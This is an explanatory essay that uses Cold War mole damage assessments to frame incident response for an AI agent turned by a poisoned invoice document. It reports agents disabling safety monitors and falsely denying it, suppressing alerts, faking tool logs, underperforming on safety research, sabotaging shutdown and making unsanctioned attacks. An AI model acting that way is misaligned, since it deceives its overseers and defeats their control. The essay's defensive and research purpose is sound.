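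The KGB paid Aldrich Ames on 17 May 1985. On 13 June he handed over documents that identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. He had carried the five to seven pounds of papers out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that nobody checked packages any more. He exposed the sources partly to protect himself, since sources inside the KGB might have reported him.

The gap between April and June matters because an assessor needs a date for each loss as well as one for the whole betrayal. If Ames first named a source on 13 June, his betrayal gives no reason to doubt that source's reports from before that day, but later reports are suspect. The owner of a turned agent can date losses in the same way. If the office agent first read a password on Wednesday, it can't have leaked that password on Monday.

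Ames kept spying until his arrest on 21 February 1994. The CIA's next director, John Deutch, told the public in December 1995 that the documents Ames gave the KGB during a single posting would stack 15 to 20 feet high. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Gives New Details on Damage Done by Ames* (1995) reports that his betrayal of ten sources in 1985 led to at least nine deaths, and that he went to great lengths to learn about operations involving double agents. An access list therefore has to include what a mole could learn by asking colleagues, just as an AI agent's list has to include systems it could break into.

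An inventory of everything a mole could reach overstates the loss, because no mole passes on all of it. Overstating is the safer error when deciding which sources to withdraw and which passwords to change, but it makes the inventory less useful for estimating the harm.

### Matching the losses to a suspect

The CIA noticed its losses long before it found Ames. In 1985 it suspected Edward Lee Howard, an employee it had dismissed in 1983. Howard had told the KGB about several operations, and he fled the country in September 1985.

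Investigators can test such an explanation by comparing lists. Let $L$ be everything that was lost, and $A(x)$ everything that suspect $x$ could have betrayed. A single suspect can explain all the losses only if

$$L \subseteq A(x)$$

Howard failed this test because he had never known about three of the CIA's most important sources, whose arrests the agency learned of that autumn and winter. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence eventually counted more than 20 compromised operations, and Howard could plausibly account for fewer than half.

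The CIA then looked for other causes. It suspected that the KGB was reading its communications, but tests in late 1985 produced no visible reaction. A senior official reviewed the lost cases one by one and found a separate flaw in each. New sources seemed to be surviving, so some people concluded that whatever had caused the losses had stopped.

In 1987 the KGB had one of its officers offer to sell the CIA a false explanation for its losses, with forged documents that blamed good surveillance and luck. The CIA accepted him as a source. Investigators didn't connect deposits in Ames's bank account with his meetings with Soviet officials until 1992. An attacker who can write to an AI agent's logs could also leave a false explanation, which is another reason to store the logs where the agent can't reach them.

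After Ames's arrest, some losses remained that his spying couldn't explain. In 1989, for example, someone had warned the KGB that the FBI was investigating a State Department official, Felix Bloch. The FBI came to suspect Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who had worked on that case. Agents searched his home and found a park map marked with times, which he used for jogging, and mistook it for a plan of secret exchanges. When he passed a polygraph test, investigators took this as a sign of his skill as a spy. The CIA suspended him for about 18 months.

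Kelley was innocent. In late 2000 the FBI bought a file on the mole from a former Russian intelligence officer. It included a recording of the mole's voice. Investigators expected to hear Kelley, but they recognised Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent. The FBI arrested Hanssen in February 2001.

Kelley matched the list of losses reasonably well, but the investigators had been looking mainly in the wrong organisation. Such a match is weak evidence because many people may have had access to the same secrets. Investigators have to look for evidence that would clear a suspect as well as evidence that would convict one.

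Hanssen's arrest also changed the explanation for earlier losses. In his first letter to the KGB, in October 1985, he had named three of its officers who were working for the United States. Ames had already betrayed all three, so an assessor who blamed Ames for those losses was right but had missed a second cause. The original charges dated Hanssen's spying from 1985, but he later admitted that he had started in 1979, so the assessors had six more years to examine.

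Comparing lists is easier for the office agent because its permissions are on file. If the company's payroll has leaked and the agent could never open it, the leak has another source. If the agent did have access, it may have leaked the payroll, but so may any other program or person with the same access. An owner who has found one turned agent may be tempted to blame it for everything.

### Reports that Moscow controlled

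Once the KGB knew who was spying for the CIA, it could arrest them or use them against the agency. In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, Deutch (1995) said that Ames had caused the executions of sources, revealed how the United States recruited and ran them, and let Moscow pass chosen material back through sources it controlled.

That last possibility changes how an assessor should see a source who is still at work. Suppose the KGB takes control of a share $t$ of the sources it learns about, leaves a share $u$ alone and arrests the rest. Among the exposed sources who are still reporting, the share under control is

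$$\frac{t}{t+u}$$

If the KGB arrests six of ten exposed sources, controls three and leaves one alone, three of the four still reporting are under its control. These numbers are invented, but they show why an exposed source's survival isn't reassuring. An exposed password that still works and seems not to have been misused isn't reassuring either, because an attacker may prefer to read the mail quietly.

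Richard Haver's assessment team sorted the CIA's Soviet sources since the mid-1980s by how exposed they were. The team treated information as suspect if it came from sources whom Ames admitted betraying but who had kept reporting. It considered sources credible if there was no sign that Ames or Moscow had identified them. The hardest arguments were about sources whom Ames might have betrayed or helped the KGB to find.

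The team identified about 900 reports from 1985 to 1994 to examine. Many came from sources under Soviet or Russian control, and some of these had carried a warning. CIA rules allowed officers to pass on such information if they made its doubtful origin clear, but in 95 cases they had not. Thirty-five of those reports came from sources the CIA knew or believed to be controlled, and the other 60 came from sources it suspected were controlled.

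Deutch said in December 1995 that three of the 95 had reached a president. A month earlier, Arlen Specter, chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, had put the number at 11. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Linked to at Least 35 Suspect Reports* (1995) reported that most of the 11 went to Ronald Reagan and George Bush, and at least one to Bill Clinton shortly before he took office. Congressional investigators attributed 27 of the unlabelled reports to one CIA officer, since retired. Officers in the division apparently thought they had screened out the disinformation, and worried that a warning would make readers ignore valuable material.

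### Tracing what readers had believed

The CIA's *Meeting on Support to the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995), a memo from 12 January, describes how the team planned to trace the reports' effects. The team asked the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the armed services to list sensitive reports that had had a major impact on their programmes, policies or doctrine. It would then examine the files of compromised sources for signs that their information had changed after the betrayal. Where it found a problem, it would ask the report's readers how they had used it.

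Someone at the meeting pointed out that it can be hard to recognise a report from its title. More seriously, the plan depended on readers remembering which reports had mattered, and the team said it didn't need to know about every report readers had used. Twenty minor reports that all exaggerated the same missile might have changed a reader's mind without any of them being listed.

Deutch concluded that the effect on US weapons programmes ranged from negligible to measurable "but only on the margin". The team found no major case in which Moscow had manoeuvred American or NATO negotiators into a bad arms control agreement. Specter had at first claimed that disinformation led to billions of dollars of unnecessary spending, but he was more cautious a week later.

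Larry Combest, who chaired the House intelligence committee, disputed that there had been any disinformation. He thought the reports were genuine and that Moscow had released them to make its sources believable. If he was right about that motive, a report's accuracy can't clear its source, because a controlled source needs to be right most of the time. Munirathinam's tests of poisoned memory also supported judging entries by their origin.

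Specter and his vice chairman, Bob Kerrey, objected that the CIA had not fully reviewed all the reports and that the State Department had not taken part in the survey of readers. State and Defense later did their own preliminary studies and found that the tainted reports had played no significant role in policy, doctrine or budgets. But the two departments were judging their own past decisions, which gave them some incentive to conclude that they had not been misled. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence still warned, in its account of its work in 1995 and 1996, that the true damage from Ames's disclosures might never be known.

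The corrections focused on future reports. Deutch put the National Intelligence Council, which serves all the agencies, in charge of a new process that let readers learn more about sensitive sources. He also had analysts and counterintelligence officers help vet sources from the start of each case. Only one of the 12 officers whom the CIA's inspector general held responsible still worked at the agency. Deutch reprimanded that officer, reprimanded or warned four others, and barred two more from working for the agency again.

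A warning label would have taken little effort and might have prevented much of this. Labels work for people because an analyst can keep a doubtful report in mind without relying on it. They may not be enough for an AI agent, which often follows a false memory once it is in the context. Until someone has tested labels properly, filtering out suspect records is safer.

### When the mole writes the analysis

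Ames mostly corrupted what the CIA learned from other people, whereas Ana Montes wrote the analysis herself. Cuban intelligence recruited her in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department. In 1985 she joined the DIA, where she became its leading analyst on Cuba. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001. Everything she had written for the DIA came after her recruitment, so there was no clean period to go back to. An AI agent set up from a poisoned template would have the same problem, since none of its own checkpoints would be clean.

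John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, argued in May 2002 that Montes had skewed the government's view of Cuba. She had helped draft a 1998 report that found Cuba posed no significant military threat. But the DIA had prepared that report with the CIA and other agencies, and its main conclusion may well have been right. A mole's work isn't necessarily false. To keep her access, Montes also had to write analysis good enough to win promotions and awards.

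Anyone re-examining a mole's analysis has to judge the conclusions separately from the person who wrote them. The soundest way is probably to give the original evidence to analysts who haven't read the suspect report, then compare their conclusions with the mole's. A single disagreement means little because analysts often disagree, but repeated disagreements in which the mole's judgment favors the adversary are more telling.

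Having fresh analysts redo the work helps only if the original evidence is sound. Montes knew much of what American intelligence could see in Cuba, so the Cubans could have hidden things or staged them. Fresh analysts would then start from the same misleading evidence and might honestly reach the same wrong conclusion. They would need evidence collected by methods Montes didn't know about, or collected after her arrest, once the methods had changed.

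The official assessment of the Montes case focused on the secrets she had put at risk. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005), the director of central intelligence ordered the assessment in April 2002, a month after she pleaded guilty, and the team published it in January 2005. The inspector general's staff then drew on much of the same material for their own review. They read more than 250,000 pages and more than 40 transcripts of her debriefings, and interviewed 78 current and former officials.

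They still couldn't be sure they had everything, because officials had forgotten events from years before and offices had thrown out letters, notes and minutes from before computers were common. Congress had told the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General to use the official reports on Ames and Hanssen as models. The CIA shared the Ames report, but the office asked the Justice Department repeatedly for the Hanssen report and never got it. Companies that keep their incident reports to themselves also leave one another without models to work from.

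### The cost of suspecting everyone

The CIA had once made the opposite mistake. In December 1961 a KGB officer, Anatoliy Golitsyn, defected and warned that the KGB had a mole inside the CIA. He also predicted that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him. James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, believed him. This made the mole theory almost impossible to disprove, because anyone who contradicted Golitsyn looked like a false defector.

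Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, defected in 1964 and did contradict him. The CIA held Nosenko prisoner for more than three years, much of the time in solitary confinement, before deciding that he was genuine and hiring him as a consultant.

Investigators inside the CIA examined some 40 officers and never found a mole among them. A member of Angleton's staff eventually concluded that Angleton himself was the mole. Golitsyn had said that the mole's name began with K, and this clue helped end the career of Peter Karlow, who was innocent. The hunt also hurt the recruitment of Soviet sources, though former officers disagree about how badly. In 1980 Congress passed a law that allowed the CIA to compensate officers whose careers the hunt had damaged.

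A clue such as the first letter of a name matches too many people. If an agency of 10,000 employs one mole and 3% of its staff have a name that begins with K, the clue leaves about 300 suspects, and all but one are innocent even if the clue is correct. A second clue helps only if it is independent of the first. Much of the case against Nosenko depended on Golitsyn, so it added little to what Golitsyn had already said.

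By the mid-1980s the CIA had become reluctant to suspect its own officers. A presidential advisory board that reviewed the Howard case found that the Soviet division seemed unable to imagine one of its officers committing espionage. A common explanation for this reluctance is the memory of Angleton. The reluctance probably helped Ames spy for nine years before he was caught.

An owner can distrust AI agents more widely than a service can distrust its staff, because pausing 40 agents for a week ruins no careers and the owner can resume them exactly as they were. But the pause stops their work, and some agents may never restart if each must first be proven clean. Golitsyn's logic is also a risk. An owner who treats every good test result as a sign that the agent is hiding something has no way to end the investigation, so it is better to decide in advance which results would count in the agent's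 favour.

### The steps side by side

| Step | Exposed mole | Turned agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date the betrayal | Recruitment or first contact | First hostile input | The owner may have a checkpoint from before that date |
| List what was within reach | Clearances, files and colleagues | Permissions, credentials and network routes | The owner can often read the agent's permissions from a file |
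| Find out what went out | Seized papers, payments and debriefings | Tool calls and network logs | The agent's logs may record every action |
| Isolate doubtful information | Tainted reports | Poisoned memories and artifacts | The owner can filter out a memory, but a reader can't unlearn a report |
| Replace what is exposed | Sources and methods | Credentials and security settings | A new password takes minutes, while a lost source may be dead |
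| Inform others | Readers and partner agencies | Customers and the owners of other agents | Services normally don't tell foreign partners about the weaknesses behind a leak |

Tainted reports are only a loose match for poisoned memories. The reports in the 1995 affair came from people other than Ames, after he had told the KGB who they were and how the CIA checked them. The closer parallel is an outside source of information that an attacker can exploit because of what a turned agent disclosed. Suppose the office agent told the attacker that the company phones suppliers only about payments above $10,000. The attacker can then send false invoices for $9,900. Cleaning the agent's memory wouldn't stop them, because the weakness is now in the company's rule. The owner has to change the rule and recheck every invoice just below the limit since the disclosure.

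Montes's reports correspond to the agent's own artifacts, such as the sales analysis, which someone can also redo from the original evidence.

The damage assessment on Ames took about 19 months and the one on Montes about 33. No company can leave its passwords unchanged for that long, so the two-phase approach from the Ames case suits the owner of a turned AI agent well, even when there is no trial to protect. The owner can use the inventory to decide what to revoke at once, then take longer to study what happened.

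### Where the comparison breaks down

The CIA couldn't rerun events to find out what the Pentagon would have bought without the 95 reports, or whether Ames would have stayed loyal without his debts. The owner of an AI agent can rerun it with and without the false record. The owner can learn a lot about the agent this way, but little about the outside world, because a client who has already read a misleading letter can't unread it.

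An agent's owner can also copy it, pause it halfway through a task and read everything in its memory, whereas investigators have to rely largely on questioning to learn what a captured mole remembers. But the agent's records may be unreliable, since agents in the July attack faked some of the tool calls in their transcripts. Even a perfect log shows only what information got out, not who read it afterwards.

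The greatest difference is that one document can turn many copies of an agent on the same day, while the KGB had to recruit its moles one at a time. Each mole also had a single job and a limited set of contacts. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent read the same document. At the rates that Pulipaka and colleagues measured, about 65 would carry the false memory into later sessions if they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and about 915 if they ran on GPT-5.5.

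Copies of a model are also poor checks on one another. If two people check documents independently and each misses 10% of forgeries, about 1% will get past both. Two copies of a model tend to miss the same forgeries, so close to 10% could get past both. A service that doubts one analyst can ask another with a different background, but an agent's owner needs a different model or a person for an independent second opinion.

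One advantage of the copies being similar is that once investigators know which false record turned one agent, they can search every other agent's memory for it within minutes. The FBI, by contrast, learned very little from Hanssen's arrest about how to recognise the next mole.

Neither an intelligence service nor an agent's owner can take back a leaked secret, but they can sometimes make it worthless. A service can move a source to safety or abandon a plan that the adversary has read, and an owner can change a password. For secrets that keep their value, the directive on damage assessments calls for an estimate of how likely the material is to reach someone else. The owner of a turned agent should make the same estimate for the invoices the stranger received.

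## Can a turned agent be questioned like a captured mole?

The office agent's owner can ask it why it sent Thursday's invoice to a stranger. The answer may lead investigators to the document that turned the agent, but it may also be false. The owner also has less leverage over the agent than prosecutors have over a captured mole.

### How Ames and Hanssen came to talk

A captured mole has little reason to help the people who caught him, so American prosecutors give him a reason with a plea agreement. He pleads guilty and promises to answer questions truthfully in return for leniency. Investigators then debrief him in a long series of interviews.

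Aldrich Ames pleaded guilty in April 1994 and immediately received a life sentence without parole, so any leniency in return for his cooperation had to go to someone else. His wife, Rosario, had pleaded guilty to helping him. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that her sentencing would wait four months so that prosecutors could first judge how well he cooperated.

FBI and CIA interrogators questioned Ames for five months. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Appears Convinced Spy Ames Has Nothing Left to Tell* (1994) describes how they checked one of his answers. His description of his main Soviet contact matched no known Russian intelligence officer, and he couldn't find the man in their photographs. Then he mentioned a meeting in Bogotá the previous November, when the FBI had been filming him. Agents retrieved the film, and Ames pointed to a man who had approached him in a shopping mall. His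 questioners believed him again, although the film could confirm only that one meeting.

A polygraph, which records signs of stress such as pulse and breathing, could not replace such checks. Ames had passed CIA polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying, according to WETA's *DC's Spy Mailboxes* (2024).

Robert Hanssen had more to lose. According to PBS NewsHour's *Former FBI Agent Hanssen Pleads Guilty to Spying* (2001), his agreement gave him life in prison instead of the death penalty if officials decided he had cooperated truthfully and fully. He gave about 75 days of interviews, by his lawyer's count, and the agencies involved disagreed about how honest he had been. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Question FBI Spy's Candor* (2002) reports that the FBI was broadly satisfied. Much of what he said matched its own findings, and some of it was new and damaging to him, including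 his betrayal of Dmitri Polyakov, a senior Soviet intelligence official.

A CIA-led damage assessment team suspected that he was using a poor memory as an excuse to hide things. The Justice Department's inspector general found his answers often contradictory or illogical, and particularly doubted what he said about his money and motives. His polygraph results were questionable. Prosecutors honoured the agreement anyway, because they couldn't prove that he had broken it.

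Investigators could use their files to check Hanssen's account of what he had passed on, but no file recorded his motives. An agent's owner can likewise use logs to confirm what the agent did, but the logs are much less helpful for working out why.

The owner also has no comparable bargain to offer, because an agent has no prison sentence to shorten and nobody knows whether it wants anything the owner could promise. But the owner can disconnect a copy's tools, question it, restore it to the same state and question it again. Hanssen could remember what he had said the week before, but a restored copy doesn't remember the earlier questioning. If 50 copies give a dozen different reasons for the same action, most of those reasons must be wrong, but even if all 50 agree, they may share the same mistake.

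### Two false answers

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database during a freeze on changes, then reported that a rollback could not restore it. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. If he had relied on that report, he would have given up recoverable data.

In October 2026 an OpenAI agent gave a false answer about its own conduct. The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, was moving a program to a new set-up. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), another agent had told it never to disable the software that monitors agents for misbehaviour. When it handed the job to a subagent, it weakened the instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the code they were copying. The agent and subagent both took that as permission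 to remove the monitor. The migration also replaced a test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent.

When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent replied, "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it," as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. Comparing the code before and after the change is enough to disprove this.

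Three days earlier, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol had suppressed safety alerts, then told a researcher that no messages had been sent, without mentioning the suppression. Nobody had turned either agent, but the owner of a turned agent may get similar answers and should ask about specific actions, because a general question makes omissions easy. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI's November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work.

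Agents also seldom volunteer information. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts from the July incident for agents that thought of alerting a human to what the others were doing. They found between three and six, but none of them alerted a human.

### Mistake or lie?

Confabulation means filling a gap in one's knowledge with a plausible but false account, without trying to mislead. Deception means giving a false account in order to mislead, despite having the correct information. The same sentence can be either, so its wording rarely shows which it is.

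The Replit agent's claim about the rollback looks like confabulation. The agent probably lacked information about what the rollback function could do, and the claim brought it no obvious benefit.

The Astra agent's denial is harder to classify. The agent had considered whether to keep the monitor, and its answer hid the removal. But it had delegated the work, and its use of the word "enabled" may reflect a mistaken belief that the monitor was not in use. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation. It thinks the behaviour could be a "benign" form of over-persistence, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

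A false account may not be a consistent cover story. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of tasks and told them to allow a shutdown. Some sabotaged the shutdown and, when asked about it, claimed to have followed a nonexistent instruction to override it. Others copied out the real instruction correctly and then reported doing the opposite. Palisade Research writes that the models would sometimes "lie or hallucinate", but does not say which.

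To help determine whether ignorance explains the Astra agent's denials, investigators could show copies of the agent the record of the code change and then ask about the monitor. If the denials stopped, the agent had probably lacked the information or lost track of it. If they continued, ignorance would be a poor explanation. In related work, OpenAI plans to resample how the agents continue from the same point, build paired tests and examine the models' internal activity.

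### Which evidence is hardest to falsify?

Investigators need more than the agent's own account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls for activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. It also notes that public incident reports usually lack the agent's reasoning, the text that many models write while working towards an answer. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, starting with the easiest to falsify.

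| Evidence | What the agent would have to do to falsify it | What it is most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Stated explanation | Write a false sentence | Finding leads |
| Recorded reasoning | Keep its real reasons out of the text it writes while working | Plans and doubts |
| Tool logs | Tamper with the system that records its actions | What the agent did |
| Reruns of a saved copy with one input changed | Recognise the test and behave differently in it | Which input caused the action |

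This order assumes that the agent can't easily alter its logs. If it can, the logs may be no more reliable than its reasoning, and records from an outside service, such as a bank, are safer evidence.

Recorded reasoning was very useful in July. Many agents wrote openly that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's tools for monitoring reasoning, which had not been running on those tests, proved very effective when applied afterwards. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents wanted to alter the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning. The agents apparently assumed that the automated scorer wouldn't read it.

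Reasoning is most informative when the agent isn't writing it for a reader, and newer models are better at controlling what they write. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra followed instructions to change how it reasoned 60.9% of the time when its reasoning was about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra that it was monitoring the reasoning, the model sometimes wrote much less of it. Some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

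Comparing an agent's behaviour across tasks can reveal underperformance that its reasoning doesn't show. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, also by Mowshowitz, quotes an OpenAI experiment with matched coding tasks. Astra met about 16% of the hidden grading criteria when OpenAI presented the tasks as work on AI capabilities, but about 10% when it presented them as safety research. OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the problem in real work, where most of Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly and the monitors had not flagged it as misalignment.

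The experiment does not reveal the motive. Marcus Williams, also quoted there, suggests that the model may find the tasks dubious but not want to refuse them openly.

### Altered logs

Tool logs should be better evidence than anything the agent writes, but agents faked some tool calls in the July incident. Wijk and colleagues found fakes in at least 96 transcripts, all of them small experiments and easy to spot. One transcript contained a made-up test word where the command should have produced a different one.

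The researchers found no subtler forgeries and no agent that had succeeded in rewriting earlier entries. They couldn't rule out either, because a good forgery is hard to detect and their automated search had missed some cases they already knew about. The period under investigation also ended on 13 July, and agents gained more access to OpenAI's systems after that.

OpenAI gives a more reassuring account in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, where it says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts. OpenAI may mean different logs from the ones it gave the outside researchers, or it may be counting only changes to existing entries. Its statement also covers only the attempts it noticed.

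Both investigations found that the agents were mostly trying to fool automated graders, were explicit about it in their reasoning, and made little effort to deceive people. An agent that falsifies one record may leave another intact, so investigators should compare them.

### Analysts who take the agent's side

GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis in the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, and in at least one case it adopted the agents' point of view. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The AI analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

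Both analysts were copies of Sol, so the second was not an independent check. Changing the analysts' instructions helped somewhat.

An owner should use a different model where possible and have people read a random sample of the raw records. It might also help to give one analyst only the agent's actions and another both the actions and the reasoning. If only the second analyst finds the conduct acceptable, the agent's justifications have probably swayed it.

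### Training models to confess

An owner can't offer an agent a plea agreement, so developers have tried training models in advance to be honest about misconduct. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers had GPT-5 Thinking complete a task and then write a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and admissions in it could not reduce the model's reward for the task.

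In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. The model often confessed honestly even before this training, which made only a modest difference. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well and had nothing to confess, so it isn't the share of offences that went unconfessed.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested whether honesty about small things carries over to serious ones. Researchers trained models to admit simple factual mistakes when asked, then gave them a hidden harmful goal alongside an ordinary task and questioned them under pressure to keep the goal secret. The model without this honesty training lied. Questioning detected hidden goals in the trained models almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. The trained models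 disclosed 28% to 100% of the goal's details.

Developers can also try to prevent the concealment through training. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and Apollo Research taught two models rules against deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information. The rate of such behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better because they recognised the tests.

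This training must happen before the compromise, and an owner who rents a model depends on its developer to do it. A mole knows whom he works for, but a turned agent may also not know that it was turned. The office agent may treat the false invoice rule as its user's own wish, so it could truthfully answer no if asked whether it has served anyone else.

### Can a model report its own motives?

Even a model that is trying to be honest may not know why it acted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows that an explanation can leave out the real cause.

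Models seem to have some access to their internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), also from Anthropic, describes experiments in which a researcher added a pattern of activity representing a concept to a model's internal processing, then asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and almost never reported one when none had been added. If a turned agent's reports about its motives follow the same pattern, a specific admission is worth following up, but a denial is only weak evidence that the agent has nothing to admit.

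### Rerunning Thursday without the rule

MemAudit looks for bad memories by rerunning a task with one memory removed at a time. This kind of test, called a counterfactual rerun, can also check an agent's explanation of what it did.

Suppose the office agent says it sent the extra copy because the client had asked for one. Investigators restore its state from just before Thursday's invoice and disconnect the email tool. They give the copies the same tool replies the original received, so that nothing reveals the test. Then they run three versions 20 times each. The results here are invented.

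| What the copies receive | Runs that send the invoice to the stranger |
|---|---|
| Everything from Thursday | 17 of 20 |
| Everything except the false rule and the notes derived from it | 1 of 20 |
| Everything except the client's message | 16 of 20 |

Removing the rule cuts the share of runs that misdirect the invoice from 85% to 5%, while removing the client's message makes almost no difference. The rule was therefore the main cause, and the agent's explanation was probably wrong. The reruns don't show whether the agent was lying. Investigators should also read the one run that misdirected the invoice without the rule, because the attacker may have planted something else.

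Replays of a language model vary, so one run of each version can mislead. If the true rates are 85% and 5%, a single run of each of the first two versions would show the expected difference only 81% of the time. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates, $p_1 - p_2$. With $n$ runs of each version, its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

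With 20 runs of each version, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, far less than the 80-point difference in the example. Detecting a weaker cause takes many more runs. If an input raised the rate from 20% to 30%, the standard error with 20 runs of each version would be 14 points, larger than the 10-point effect. It would take about 150 runs of each version for the effect to be twice the standard error.

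Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. In the shutdown tests, Palisade Research ran the same script 100 times on each model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown 7 times, codex-mini 12 times and o4-mini once. If o3's true rate was 7%, ten runs would have shown no sabotage almost half the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take 42 runs at that rate, and 299 runs at a rate of 1%.

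A rerun needs the same model, with the full context, memory and tool replies from the original run. If the owner rents the model, the provider may have replaced it. If the agent falsified the logged replies, the rerun will repeat the falsehood. Even when everything matches, the model may recognise that it is being tested, and OpenAI's newest models show more signs of this than earlier ones.

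## When can the agent go back to work?

The office agent was clean on Sunday but still stored the supplier's false rule on Monday. Restoring Sunday's checkpoint brings back the same model with the same weakness, so the same document could turn the agent again. The owner therefore has to change the agent's surroundings before restarting it, and check that the changes work.

### Changes before the restart

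The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises responders to block or strip the hostile content and prevent the system from retrieving it again. For the office agent, this means removing the PDF from the inbox, the search index and any shared folder. But the attacker may control the supplier's mailbox, and next week's delivery terms could contain the same request in other words. Requiring the user's approval before text from an attachment becomes a stored preference would help more.

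The agent also had more freedom than its job required, because it only needs to email invoices to customers. A mail server that rejected any other recipient would have stopped Thursday's copy, whatever was in the agent's memory. Six cyber agencies from five countries give similar advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They want people, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval, and they recommend issuing credentials for powerful actions only at the moment of use.

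Shared stores such as the supplier list have to be clean before the restart too. New credentials should come last, after the tests.

### Testing the restored agent

The tests should run on a copy of the agent, with stand-ins for its email and payment tools that record what it tries to do. The most direct test is to give the copy Monday's PDF again. A copy that ignores the PDF in conversation may still store the rule, so the test has to continue until the session ends and the memory system has written its notes, and then into a new session where the copy has an invoice to send. One replay is not enough, because the same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026, *When the Playbook Breaks*).

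The starting point of a replay also affects how many clean runs it takes to be confident that a behaviour is gone. In AISI's test of July 2026, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When Anthropic restarted the model from a particular point in one transcript, it began the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of runs, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. If a turned agent still has a behaviour that appears in 21% of full runs, ten full reruns will all be clean about 10% of the time. If the behaviour appears in 83% of replays from a chosen point, two replays will both be clean only about 3% of the time.

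An agent that resists the original PDF may still follow a reworded one, so the owner can test versions that change the address, move the sentence into an email, translate it or split it between two documents. The owner can also use variations to test a proposed fix. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the July incident in simulation. In some reruns they edited the summary of the model's progress to state that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, so an owner could not have relied on such a warning as a fix.

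Other tests should contain nothing hostile. In these, the copy sends ordinary invoices in fresh sessions, because an agent retrieves a planted memory mainly during related tasks. The owner should log which memories the copy retrieves in each session and count the test as failed if any of them is poisoned, even if the invoice goes to the right place, because the agent may follow that memory next time.

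The last check is whether the agent still has the information it needs, such as a client's new address or the rule about confirming bank details by phone. Clean-ups in *MemSecBench* often lost memories the agent needed. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a fix can change behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas, so the owner should rerun all the tests after every change.

### How little a clean result proves

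Suppose the agent relapses with probability $p$ in each trial. The chance that $n$ independent trials are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero, but the trials can't show that.

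| Clean trials, no relapse | Upper bound on the relapse rate | Misdirected invoices at that rate, if the agent sends 50 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13 a week |
| 30 | 10% | 5 a week |
| 100 | 3% | 3 every two weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 1 every two weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 20 weeks |

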